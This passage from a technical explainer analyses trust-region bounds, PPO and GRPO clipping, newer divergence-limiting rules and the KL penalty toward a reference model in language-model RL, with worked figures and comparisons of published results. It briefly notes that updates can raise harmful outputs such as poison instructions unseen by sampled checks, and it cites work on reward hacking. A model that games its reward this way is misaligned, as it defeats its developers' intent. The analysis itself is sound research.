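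The Mixed bound uses the sequence-level KL to limit how much the two policies' context distributions can differ at every position. If that KL is 0.01 nats, the TV distance between those distributions is at most 0.071, and the error is at most 8.2. This requires more information than the token maximum, which only limits the sequence-level KL to 0.41 nats. At 0.41 nats, the Mixed bound would be 52, which is worse than the Pinsker-Marginal bound.

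The Adaptive bound starts from the identity for Δ. It replaces the maximum TV at the current token with the average over the old policy's contexts, but still uses a maximum for the tokens that follow. The bound is a tenth as large if the average is a tenth of the maximum at every position, and no smaller if the two are equal throughout.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | From KL limits only | With smaller TVs also known |
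|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | at most 35.0 | at most 24.7 |

The right-hand column shows the values if the maximum token TV is 0.005 and the sequence-level TV is 0.05, both below the limits Pinsker's inequality would give. Within either column, the improvement is about 205-fold. Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but those two figures come from different columns.

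### What the figures allow a developer to conclude

The bound of 4.1 in Li and colleagues' example is still vacuous, because it is about four times the largest possible change in reward. They nevertheless present their results as the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long responses. To certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1. A gain that large is impossible, so predicting one would be a sign that the surrogate had failed.

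The figures of 35.0 and 8.2 are too large to certify any improvement. For a reward between 0 and 1, the predicted gain is at most the sum of the average token TVs, which cannot exceed 29 given only the token limit, or 4.5 if the sequence-level KL is 0.01.

The same formulas give useful limits for short responses or much smaller updates. At 100 tokens and the same token KL, the Pinsker-Marginal bound is 0.13, so a predicted gain of 0.2 would guarantee an improvement. At 4,096 tokens, the bound falls below 1 only if the maximum token KL is below about 0.000003 nats. The training experiments in the same paper allow token KLs of up to 0.05, where the bound is about 2,600.

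The direct guarantee gives much tighter bounds for the same response. If the token KL is at most 0.0001 nats, the sequence-level KL is at most 0.41, and the average reward can change by at most 0.45. If the sequence-level KL is 0.01, the average reward can change by at most 0.07, so an average of 0.60 would stay between 0.53 and 0.67. The probability of any kind of output would also change by at most seven percentage points. Within either limit, the update could raise or lower the average reward.

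The 0.45 bound depends on a maximum over contexts, which developers cannot confirm from samples, but the 0.07 bound depends only on the sequence-level KL, which they can estimate. If they average that KL over prompts, the 0.07 bound applies to the prompt mix as a whole, not to each prompt.

The direct guarantee also shows how loose the error bounds are. The surrogate's error is the difference between the actual and predicted changes, so it is at most the sum of their sizes. If the sequence-level KL is 0.01, the direct guarantee limits the actual change to 0.07. If the surrogate also predicts a gain of 0.05, its error is at most 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12, whereas the Mixed bound for the same update is 8.2.

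### Early tokens

An early change affects more of the response than a late one, because every later token depends on it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses this to derive a bound that weights the average TV at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a 4,096-token response, the first token has a weight of 4,095 and the last has a weight of 0. The first 1,200 tokens account for half of the total weight.

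The error comes from pairs of tokens that both changed. The bound assigns each pair to the earlier token because developers can average that token's TV over the old policy's samples. For the later token, they still have to use the maximum TV over contexts, since the earlier change may have made a rare context common.

The paper then adds a limit on how much TV may accumulate. At every point in the response, the weighted average of the token TVs so far must be at most b. Because this holds from the beginning, a policy cannot make large changes to the early tokens and compensate with small ones later. If ℓ is the loosest limit on any single token, the penalty is

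2ξT(T − 1) × ℓ × b

With a uniform limit α on every token and no limit on the running average, the bound would be 2ξT(T − 1)α². The new bound replaces one factor of α with the running average, which can be much smaller, but it still grows quadratically with the sequence length T.

One training setup in the paper uses a per-token limit that gradually relaxes from 0.15 to 0.1875, a running average of at most 0.015, and responses of about 8,000 tokens. For rewards of at most 1, the penalty falls eightfold, from about 2.9 million to 360,000, but the bound is still far from informative. The whole improvement comes from limiting the running average. Relaxing the limit for later tokens makes the bound 25% larger, but it allows more freedom where changes have less effect.

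### Is quadratic growth real?

Whether an error can actually grow with the square of the horizon depends on how the task gives reward and on which divergence is limited. The clearest matching example comes from a related problem. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) compares the return of one policy in two versions of an environment, such as the real one and an imperfect model of it. If the next-state probabilities differ by at most α in TV, the standard bound on the difference in return is γα/(1 − γ)², which again contains the squared effective horizon.

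Lobel and Parr's example has one state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the altered version, each step has a probability α of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. This is essentially the fatal-action task, except that the risk comes from the environment instead of the policy. Lobel and Parr calculate the loss and prove that no other pair of environments with the same α and the same rewards can produce a larger one. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100.

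| Probability of falling, per step | Actual loss, and tight bound | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 990 |

For small α, the loss does grow quadratically with the horizon, because a longer horizon brings more chances to fall and more reward to lose after a fall. The loss then levels off because a system can only fall once, but the standard bound keeps rising as if the same probability could be lost again at every step. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − α of the overlap remains after each step, and it never becomes negative.

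*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) adds further correction terms to the surrogate, and its performance guarantee also requires small policy changes. The sum of absolute probability differences must be less than (1 − γ)/γ, which at γ = 0.99 means a TV distance below about 0.005.

Most language-model training gives one bounded reward for the whole response, so a failure at the first token lowers the reward no more than a failure at the last. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) uses a similar condition in research on exploration, assuming a total reward of at most 1. Suppose a response earns 1 unless it contains a fatal token, which the old policy almost never generates and the new policy generates with probability α at each position. The average reward falls by 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ, which is at most the linear bound Tα from the previous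 section.

The surrogate's error in this example grows quadratically at first. The surrogate predicts a loss of Tα, which exceeds the true loss by about T(T − 1)α²/2 when Tα is small. That excess is a quarter of Qi and colleagues' quadratic bound, so the bound is tight to within a factor of about four for small changes. At 4,096 tokens and a TV of 0.0071, the surrogate predicts a loss of 29 when the actual loss is 1. A TV limit alone allows this error of 28, and the Coupling bound of 113.8 is about four times as large.

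A KL limit of 0.0001 nats rules this case out. For a token that the old policy almost never writes, KL(old‖new) is about equal to the new probability, so α can be at most about 0.0001. The surrogate then predicts a loss of 0.41 and the actual loss is 0.34, an error of 0.07. The quadratic bound is 0.34 when computed from a direct measurement of the TV and 1,677 when computed from the KL, because converting KL to TV makes the bound about 5,000 times larger.

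Pinsker's inequality is fairly tight for a different kind of change. Suppose every token is a fair coin flip, and the new policy raises the probability of heads by 0.0071. The KL is again 0.0001 nats per token. Over 4,096 tokens, the expected number of heads rises by 29, but the standard deviation across responses is 32, so the two distributions over responses still overlap a great deal. Their TV is about 0.35, close to the direct limit of 0.45. If responses are scored between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error can be at most about 0.19, yet the Pinsker-Marginal bound is 35.0. A different pair of policies might do worse than either example, but the direct guarantee would still limit the actual change in reward to 0.45.

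## What TRPO, PPO and their successors limit in practice

The trust-region bounds require a limit on the divergence in every context a policy can reach. The methods developers use limit quantities that are easier to compute. TRPO limits the average divergence over sampled states, and most language-model training only loosely limits the likelihood ratio of each sampled token.

### TRPO limits a sampled average

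TRPO replaces the theorem's penalty on the maximum KL with a fixed limit, δ, on KL(old‖new) averaged over the states in the current batch. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives tractability as the reason for replacing the maximum. Developers choose δ by experience rather than deriving it from the theorem's coefficient.

TRPO computes the direction and length of each update by approximating the surrogate as a linear function of the model's parameters and the average KL as a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the KL measured on the batch is at most δ and the measured surrogate has improved.

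This does limit divergence, but only on average over the states in one batch. In a batch of 50,000 states, the average KL is 0.01 nats if the KL is 5 nats at each of 100 states and the policy does not change at the rest. The average does not include states outside the batch.

### How PPO and GRPO clip

TRPO's quadratic approximation requires a lot of computation for large models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, replaced TRPO's constraint with a change to the objective. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 variant now common for language models, makes the same change.

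1. The old policy writes a batch of responses, and the system stores the probability of each token.
2. The system scores the responses and converts the scores to advantages. PPO normally uses a second network for this. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward and usually divides by the standard deviation, so every token in a response gets the same advantage.
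3. Before each gradient step, the system computes every token's likelihood ratio ρ, which is its current probability divided by the stored one.
4. Each token contributes the following to the objective, where A is its advantage and "clip" moves any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Where this expression is flat, the token has no gradient and does not influence the update.

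| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in the rewarded direction.

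### Why clipping does not limit divergence

Clipping does not guarantee the limits on TV and KL that would follow if the ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every token in the vocabulary, in every context. Under that condition, TV could not exceed 0.1 in any context, because it is half the average distance between the ratio and 1 under the old policy. *EPIC* derives the corresponding limit on the maximum KL, which is about 0.02 nats.

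Clipping does not pull a token's probability ratio back once it has passed the limit. When the ratio of a token with a positive advantage passes 1.2, that token's gradient becomes zero, so it no longer affects the update. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to PPO and to newer methods that discard gradients in the same way. Other tokens still have gradients, and because they update the same parameters, they can push the ratio further past the limit.

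Clipping does not affect the first gradient step on each batch. The old and new policies are still identical, so every ratio is 1 and the learning rate alone determines how far the step goes. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with one update per batch, so every step was a first step. GRPO improved at first and then collapsed during the 800-step run, while the policy drifted far from the reference model.

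Clipping can stabilize training when there are several updates per batch, even though it does not enforce a limit on divergence. With two updates per batch, removing clipping made GRPO unstable within 300 steps, while removing the ratio's reweighting of the gradient made almost no difference. One GRPO variant stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping, which Zhang et al. attribute to its smaller updates.

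A second reason is that the ratio covers only the sampled token. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

| Sampled token's probability | Likelihood ratio | Outside 0.8 to 1.2? | Probability moved | KL(old‖new), at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.009 nats |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 | 0.18 nats |

The change that PPO permits moves about 19 times as much probability as the one it clips. Qi et al. conclude that clipping is too strict on rare tokens and too lenient on common ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.08 can rise by at most 0.016 before PPO clips the change. A widely used looser limit, 1.28 times the old probability, never applies to tokens above 0.78, because no probability can exceed 1.

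Whether this strictness is a fault depends on which behavior matters. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 will usually affect average reward more. But if the rare token is the first word of a harmful answer, the hundredfold rise is more worrying, and clipping is the more cautious rule. Clipping only slows the rise, though, because a token whose probability grows by 20% per batch still gets from 0.0001 to 0.01 in 26 batches.

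Clipping applies only to the contexts in the sampled responses. If a batch contains only mathematics problems, none of its probability ratios measure how the model now responds to a request for poison instructions, even though the update changes the parameters that determine that response.

### Earlier evidence from games and simulated robots

Researchers questioned PPO's trust region well before PPO was routinely used in language models. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO and TRPO on simulated robots and found that clipping alone did not keep the ratios in range. How far the policy moved depended heavily on implementation details that papers often treated as minor, and those details also accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan, 2020) showed that PPO does not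 confine the ratio or enforce a well-defined trust region. It proposed using the KL divergence to decide when to clip, and reversing the gradient beyond the limit instead of setting it to zero.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained standard agents on Atari games and counted the states in which the agent's preferred action changed between updates. A single update changed it in roughly a tenth of states, far more than learning the game would seem to require. They thought the most likely cause was the noisy updates of deep networks.

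That figure does not carry over directly to language models. These agents estimate a value for each action and choose the highest, so a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. A language model samples from its probabilities, which the same change would barely alter. The agents also had no trust region. But in language models too, an update computed from one set of situations can change behavior in many others, and a limit on sampled ratios does not measure those changes.

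### Divergence before any learning

Large training systems usually generate responses with one engine, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. The Trust Region Masking paper by Li and colleagues attributes such differences in probability to several causes. The engines use different numerical precision and add rounded numbers in different orders, which can change the sum. In mixture-of-experts models, these rounding differences cause the routing changes described in the previous section. Many systems also generate responses while training continues, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old.

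The sampling and training engines usually assign similar probabilities to the same token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in *Train What You Deploy* and recorded gaps of about 1% to 2%. But when the gap is large, clipping can fail to limit its effect. Suppose the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900, and if the advantage is negative, PPO doesn't clip it, so a numerical discrepancy between the engines multiplies the token's gradient by 900.

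Developers must also choose which engine's probability to use as the old one. Many open-source systems recompute it with the training engine. That makes every ratio exactly 1 at the first step, so the clipping rule doesn't account for the mismatch between the engines. Qi and colleagues tested this choice by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so that stable training should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, and so did a method that clipped relative to recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues' own method, DPPO, came close to a perfect score with the sampling engine's probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones.

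### Newer rules

**DPPO** (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the ratio with a divergence. It drops a token's gradient if the next-token distribution has moved by more than a threshold and the gradient would push the token's probability further from its old value. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it using either the change in the sampled token's probability or the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Qi and colleagues found the two versions perform about equally well.

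They also looked for the updates that cause collapse. Starting from an unconstrained method, they blocked updates only for tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although such tokens made up no more than 0.5% of updates, while a threshold of 0.8 failed to stabilize it. The result is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but weaker evidence for measuring TV. PPO would block the same updates, because a token whose probability falls by 0.5 always has a ratio of 0.5 or less. Another experiment supports DPPO more directly. Removing the clipping limits only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn substantially faster.

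DPPO still doesn't push a token's probability back toward the old policy once it has moved too far. Yao and colleagues add this correction by scaling the gradient smoothly. If a token's update points away from the old policy, they multiply its gradient by 1 minus the ratio of its probability change to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a change of 0.1 halves the gradient, and a change of 0.3 reverses it at half strength.

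**CPPO** (Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization) combines DPPO's rule with the two limits described in the previous section, one on each token's TV and one on the running average (the budget). Suppose these limits are 0.15 and 0.015, ignoring the adjustment for position. If the first 100 tokens had an average TV of 0.015, the next token's TV can be as high as 0.15. If they averaged 0.016, the next token's limit falls to 0.05, and if they averaged 0.0165, it falls to zero.

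*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares CPPO with other rules on competition mathematics. The scores below are each rule's best average accuracy on three years of AIME problems during training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum KL | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average KL | 49.0 |
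| CPPO | 54.8 |

On a smaller model, randomly reassigning the position-dependent limits among tokens lowered accuracy, so their order matters as well as their variety. However, for models without earlier post-training, including this one, CPPO sets each response's budget from that response's own divergences, within a twofold range, so responses on which the policy has changed more can get a larger budget.

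**Trust Region Masking** computes KL(old‖new) over the full vocabulary for each token and discards the whole response if the largest value exceeds a limit. Li and colleagues argue that removing only the token that exceeds the limit is not enough, because later tokens depend on it and the two policies still differ just as much.

In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO's clipping made training less stable. Limiting either the maximum KL divergence to 0.05 nats or the average to 0.001 nats kept training stable. Limits twice as loose kept it stable only when applied together.

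A limit on the maximum per-token divergence discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the rule discards 10% of 1,000-token responses and 55% of 8,000-token ones. *FlashREINFORCE* therefore limits the average divergence over the response. With the average limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on responses generated about four updates earlier. In separate tests, masking individual tokens led to collapse near update 1,200, and accuracy without any rule leveled off after about 4,000 updates.

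EPIC uses the likelihood ratio r of the response so far, which is the product of the token ratios. The average of r − 1 − ln r under the old policy is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over partial responses of that length. EPIC sets a limit on this quantity that grows with length, adjusts the limit for how probable the text was, and converts it into a range for r.

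EPIC clips the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for a partial response when it falls outside a set range. With the published settings, and an old policy that gave each token a typical probability of 0.8, that range is about 0.25 to 5.1 after 1,000 tokens. If every token has become 0.2% more likely, the partial response has become 7.4 times more likely, so EPIC clips it, while GRPO does not because it applies its clipping to each token's ratio separately, and each ratio is only 1.002.

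The identity is exact only on average, but the clipping applies to individual responses. A response inside the range doesn't prove that the KL is within budget, because the KL also depends on unsampled responses. In *EPIC*'s own tests, with eight updates per batch and three runs of each method, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 28.7%.

### Disagreement over what to measure

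| Method | What it compares with the limit | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Ratio of the sampled token | One token's gradient |
| DPPO | Approximate TV or KL at one token | One token's gradient |
| CPPO | Approximate TV at one token, and its running average | One token's gradient |
| EPIC | Ratio of the text so far | One token's gradient |
| Trust Region Masking | Maximum or average token KL | The whole response |
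| FlashREINFORCE | Approximate average token KL | The whole response |

Developers of large models also disagree. According to *EPIC*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip token by token, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use a single ratio for the whole response.

The evidence on TV versus KL is mixed. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that the best measure was a KL term weighted by the sampled token's probability under the old policy. It raised average scores by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding compared with the usual ratio rule. But replacing TV with KL inside CPPO made little difference. The maximum KL worked for its inventors but did worst of the five rules in the CPPO comparison, which used a larger model and longer responses.

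All these experiments evaluate the rules mainly by accuracy and training stability. They can show which rule produces a model that is better at math, but a rule could do that while letting the policy move further from the old one.

### A mask is a test, not a certificate

A successful run of Trust Region Masking does not prove that the policy stayed within the trust region, as Li and colleagues explain. Their error bound assumes that the token KL is below the limit in every reachable context. If that is true, the mask never discards anything. If the mask does discard a response, the assumption is false and the bound does not apply. Discarding the response does not make the assumption true. They recommend checking that the acceptance rate stays above 70%, although strictly speaking a single rejected response refutes the assumption.

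They also derive a guarantee without this assumption, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the predicted gain. With a reward between 0 and 1 and 10% of responses rejected, the surrogate's predicted gain must exceed 0.10 for the guarantee to show any improvement, even before accounting for the other error terms. The algorithm also applies the mask before the gradient step and does not repeat the check afterwards.

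DPPO's approximation can also miss a change completely. Suppose the old policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy moves all of B's probability to token C. If A is sampled, the approximation is zero because A's probability has not changed, but the true TV is 0.5. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the approximation never exceeds the true TV.

*Train What You Deploy* supplies the missing upper limit with a method named C-DPPO (Certified DPPO). To DPPO's figure, it adds the smaller of the two total probabilities that the old and new policies give to the tokens not examined individually. In the example this adds 0.5, which is exactly the right amount. If the result is inconclusive, the method examines more tokens, up to 512. If it is still inconclusive, the method drops the update unless the update clearly points back toward the old policy.

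If these upper limits add up to at most B along essentially every response the old policy could write, the sequence-level TV is at most B. Because this condition covers all possible responses, the paper calls passing the check on sampled text "a pathwise diagnostic". The experiments did not meet the condition even on sampled text. With B set to 0.5, the sum stayed within B in about 91% of sessions for a 5-billion-parameter model and 90% for a 10-billion-parameter one.

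Those percentages probably leave out part of the method's safety margin. The paper allows for an error of 0.05 in each log-probability. In its formula, this allowance alone adds more than 0.14 to the limit for every token, which would exhaust the budget by the fourth token. C-DPPO solved three more tasks out of 100 than DPPO at each model size (37 against 34, and 44 against 41), but with one training run per method, this difference could easily be due to chance.

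If 1,000 independently sampled responses all stay within budget, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of responses across the whole prompt mix would exceed it. By the coupling argument, those responses add at most 0.003 to the limit on sequence-level TV. However, if one type of request makes up one in a thousand prompts, its responses could all exceed the budget and the sample would still have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

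## The KL penalty toward a reference model

Every rule in the previous section measures change from the policy that generated the latest batch. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the rules then measure change from that policy.

Suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each update shifts the mean. Shifting the mean by d produces a KL of d²/2 nats, so an update of 0.01 nats moves it by 0.14. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the KL from the starting distribution is 100 nats, although the KLs of the individual updates add up to 1 nat. The first and last distributions share less than two trillionths of their probability. If each update had moved the mean up or down at random, the expected KL from the start would have been 1 nat.

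Language-model training seems closer to steady drift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models with PPO and found that, without a KL penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The usual remedy is to measure divergence from a fixed reference model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this is most often the instruction-tuned model the run starts from, and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint.

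### The objective and its optimum

RLHF with a KL penalty maximizes

E_new[r] − β KL(new‖reference)

where r is the reward for a whole response and β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. The best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, we can write the KL as an expected log ratio and move the reward inside the logarithm:

E_new[r] − β KL(new‖reference) = −β E_new[ ln( new(y) / (reference(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

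The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses y, but it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

optimum(y) = reference(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(new‖optimum). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL is zero only when the policy equals the optimum. So the optimum takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and rescales.

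For the toy assistant, let the old policy be the reference and keep the same rewards on a poison request.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.9996 |
| Vague instructions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Full instructions | 0 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.000003 |

Two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference, however small β is. A large enough reward can make a response common if its probability under the reference is above zero, but no reward can raise a probability of zero.

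The method is older than large language models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces it to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to train language models on human preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The penalty keeps the target a distribution over many responses, whereas the best policy without it would write the highest-scoring response every time.

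### A price, not a budget

β fixes what a nat of divergence costs in reward. It doesn't fix how many nats the policy uses, which depends on what rewards are available. Suppose some responses earn 1 and all others 0, and β is 0.1. The optimum then depends on how often the reference already succeeds:

| Reference's success rate | Optimum's success rate | KL(optimum‖reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.69 nats |
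| 0.001 | 0.957 | 6.4 nats |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.19 nats |

On the easy prompt, the policy has little reward left to gain. On the middle one, a large divergence brings a large reward. On the hardest, the policy stays close to the reference model because the KL penalty for succeeding would exceed the reward. The same β therefore produces KLs that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trained policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its KL from the reference can't exceed 1/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any gain in reward. At β = 0.05, this limit is 20 nats.

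With a hard budget, the developer instead fixes the largest allowed KL and maximizes the reward within it. The solution has the same exponential form, but β is now whatever value makes the KL equal the budget. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it moves a penalized policy further from the reference model but leaves a policy with a hard budget unchanged. Reward-model scores have no natural scale, so a developer who copies β from another project can't infer much about the resulting KL.

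The penalty's strength also depends on whether the coefficient β multiplies the total KL or the average per token. If a program averages the token terms over the response instead of summing them, a β of 0.05 penalizes each nat of total KL by only 0.00005 in a 1,000-token response, and by even less in a longer one.

### How many nats a run uses

Reports on RL runs seldom give the total KL in nats. The clearest figures are for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best, with no training. If no two scores tie, KL(new‖reference) is ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the reward model prefers. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. They found that it takes far more KL with RL than with best-of-n to improve the true reward, and also to start damaging it.

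For reasoning runs, published accuracies give a minimum for the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without a penalty, its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.1%. If both models' test answers were ordinary samples, the data-processing inequality implies that the trained model's sequence-level KL from the starting model, averaged over the test problems, was at least 1.15 nats. The true figure is probably much higher, because changes in wording, layout and length also contribute to it.

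The last column below gives the exact TV for best-of-n, which follows from the ranking of the responses.

| Change | KL(new‖reference), nats | Pinsker: TV at most | Bretagnolle–Huber: TV at most | Actual TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K run, minimum KL | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.83 | Unknown |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | vacuous | 0.999 | 0.992 |
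| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | vacuous | 0.99998 | 0.9998 |

At 6 nats, the guarantee allows an event's probability to go from almost zero to almost one. A better inequality wouldn't help much, because best-of-1,000 sampling puts 99% of its probability on responses that the reference model produces less than 1% of the time.

The coefficient affects these totals mainly by deciding when the policy stops moving. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, so a penalty had about the same effect as stopping the run early. (They warn that this could be sensitive to the training settings.)

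### Estimating KL from samples

Training programs have to estimate the KL from tokens sampled from the policy. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators that are now standard. Let q be the reference's probability for a sampled output divided by the policy's. The table gives the results for two normal distributions, first close together and then further apart. The spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

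| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln q | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(ln q)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | q − 1 − ln q | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is the log ratio itself, which can be negative. k3 adds q − 1, whose average under the policy is zero. The addition leaves the mean unchanged, cancels much of the noise and makes every estimate at least zero. On these figures, k3 looks like the best choice.

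The k3 estimate is unbiased only when the tokens are sampled from the current policy. According to PyTorch's documentation for *k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 over tokens from any other source is still non-negative, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Such tokens are common in large systems, where they come from stale batches and from mismatches between the inference and training engines.

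A KL estimate averaged over samples can also miss rare outputs with very large log ratios. Suppose one response in 1,000 breaks down into gibberish, with a total log ratio of 2,000 nats. These responses contribute 2 nats to the true KL. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains one, the k1 estimate jumps by almost 8 nats.

k3 has a blind spot of its own, for behavior that the policy has dropped. Suppose the reference refuses a request half the time, and the trained policy refuses once in a million. The true KL(new‖reference) is 0.69 nats. In almost every batch, all the samples are compliant. From those samples, k1 gives 0.69 but k3 gives 0.19, because the missing 0.50 comes entirely from the one-in-a-million refusals, for which k3 is about 500,000. The estimator is unbiased and its samples agree perfectly, yet the figure on the developer's screen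 is less than a third of the truth.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the KL over the full vocabulary at each sampled position. That would fix the refusal example, where the two policies differ at a single token, but it would not find the gibberish if no text in the batch leads to it.

### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Even an unbiased estimate of the KL can push the policy in the wrong direction. A change to the policy's parameters alters the KL by changing both the log ratio of each response and which responses the policy produces. Automatic differentiation captures only the first effect when a program adds the estimate to the loss, and the RL update captures only the second when the program subtracts the estimate from the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out what k1 and k3 do in the loss and in the reward,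 then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics.

| Estimator and place | Expected effect | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reduces KL(new‖reference), as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Full or partial collapse in every run |
| k3 in the loss | Reduces KL(reference‖new) at each token | Stable |

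With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradients cancel on average, because probabilities always sum to one and raising some means lowering others. The penalty therefore adds only noise, even though it appears in the code. With k3 in the reward, the extra q term raises KL(reference‖new) while the rest lowers KL(new‖reference). These effects nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference, which may help explain the collapses.

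k3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular, and it penalizes the opposite direction of KL, which hardly registers behavior that the policy has taken up. So the formula for the optimum doesn't describe what such a run converges to, and neither does the 1/β limit.

k1 in the reward also gave better models. At β = 0.05, it beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other (all relative to the k3 score). k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient too, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), as long as the samples come from the current policy. With older samples, all of these versions are biased.

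### Dropping the penalty

As of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty, according to Lambert. Recipes for training reasoning differ. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 among those trained with it. The argument for removing it is that it slows learning and that there is less reason to hold the policy near its starting point when a rule checks the final answer, because such a rule is harder to fool than a reward model.

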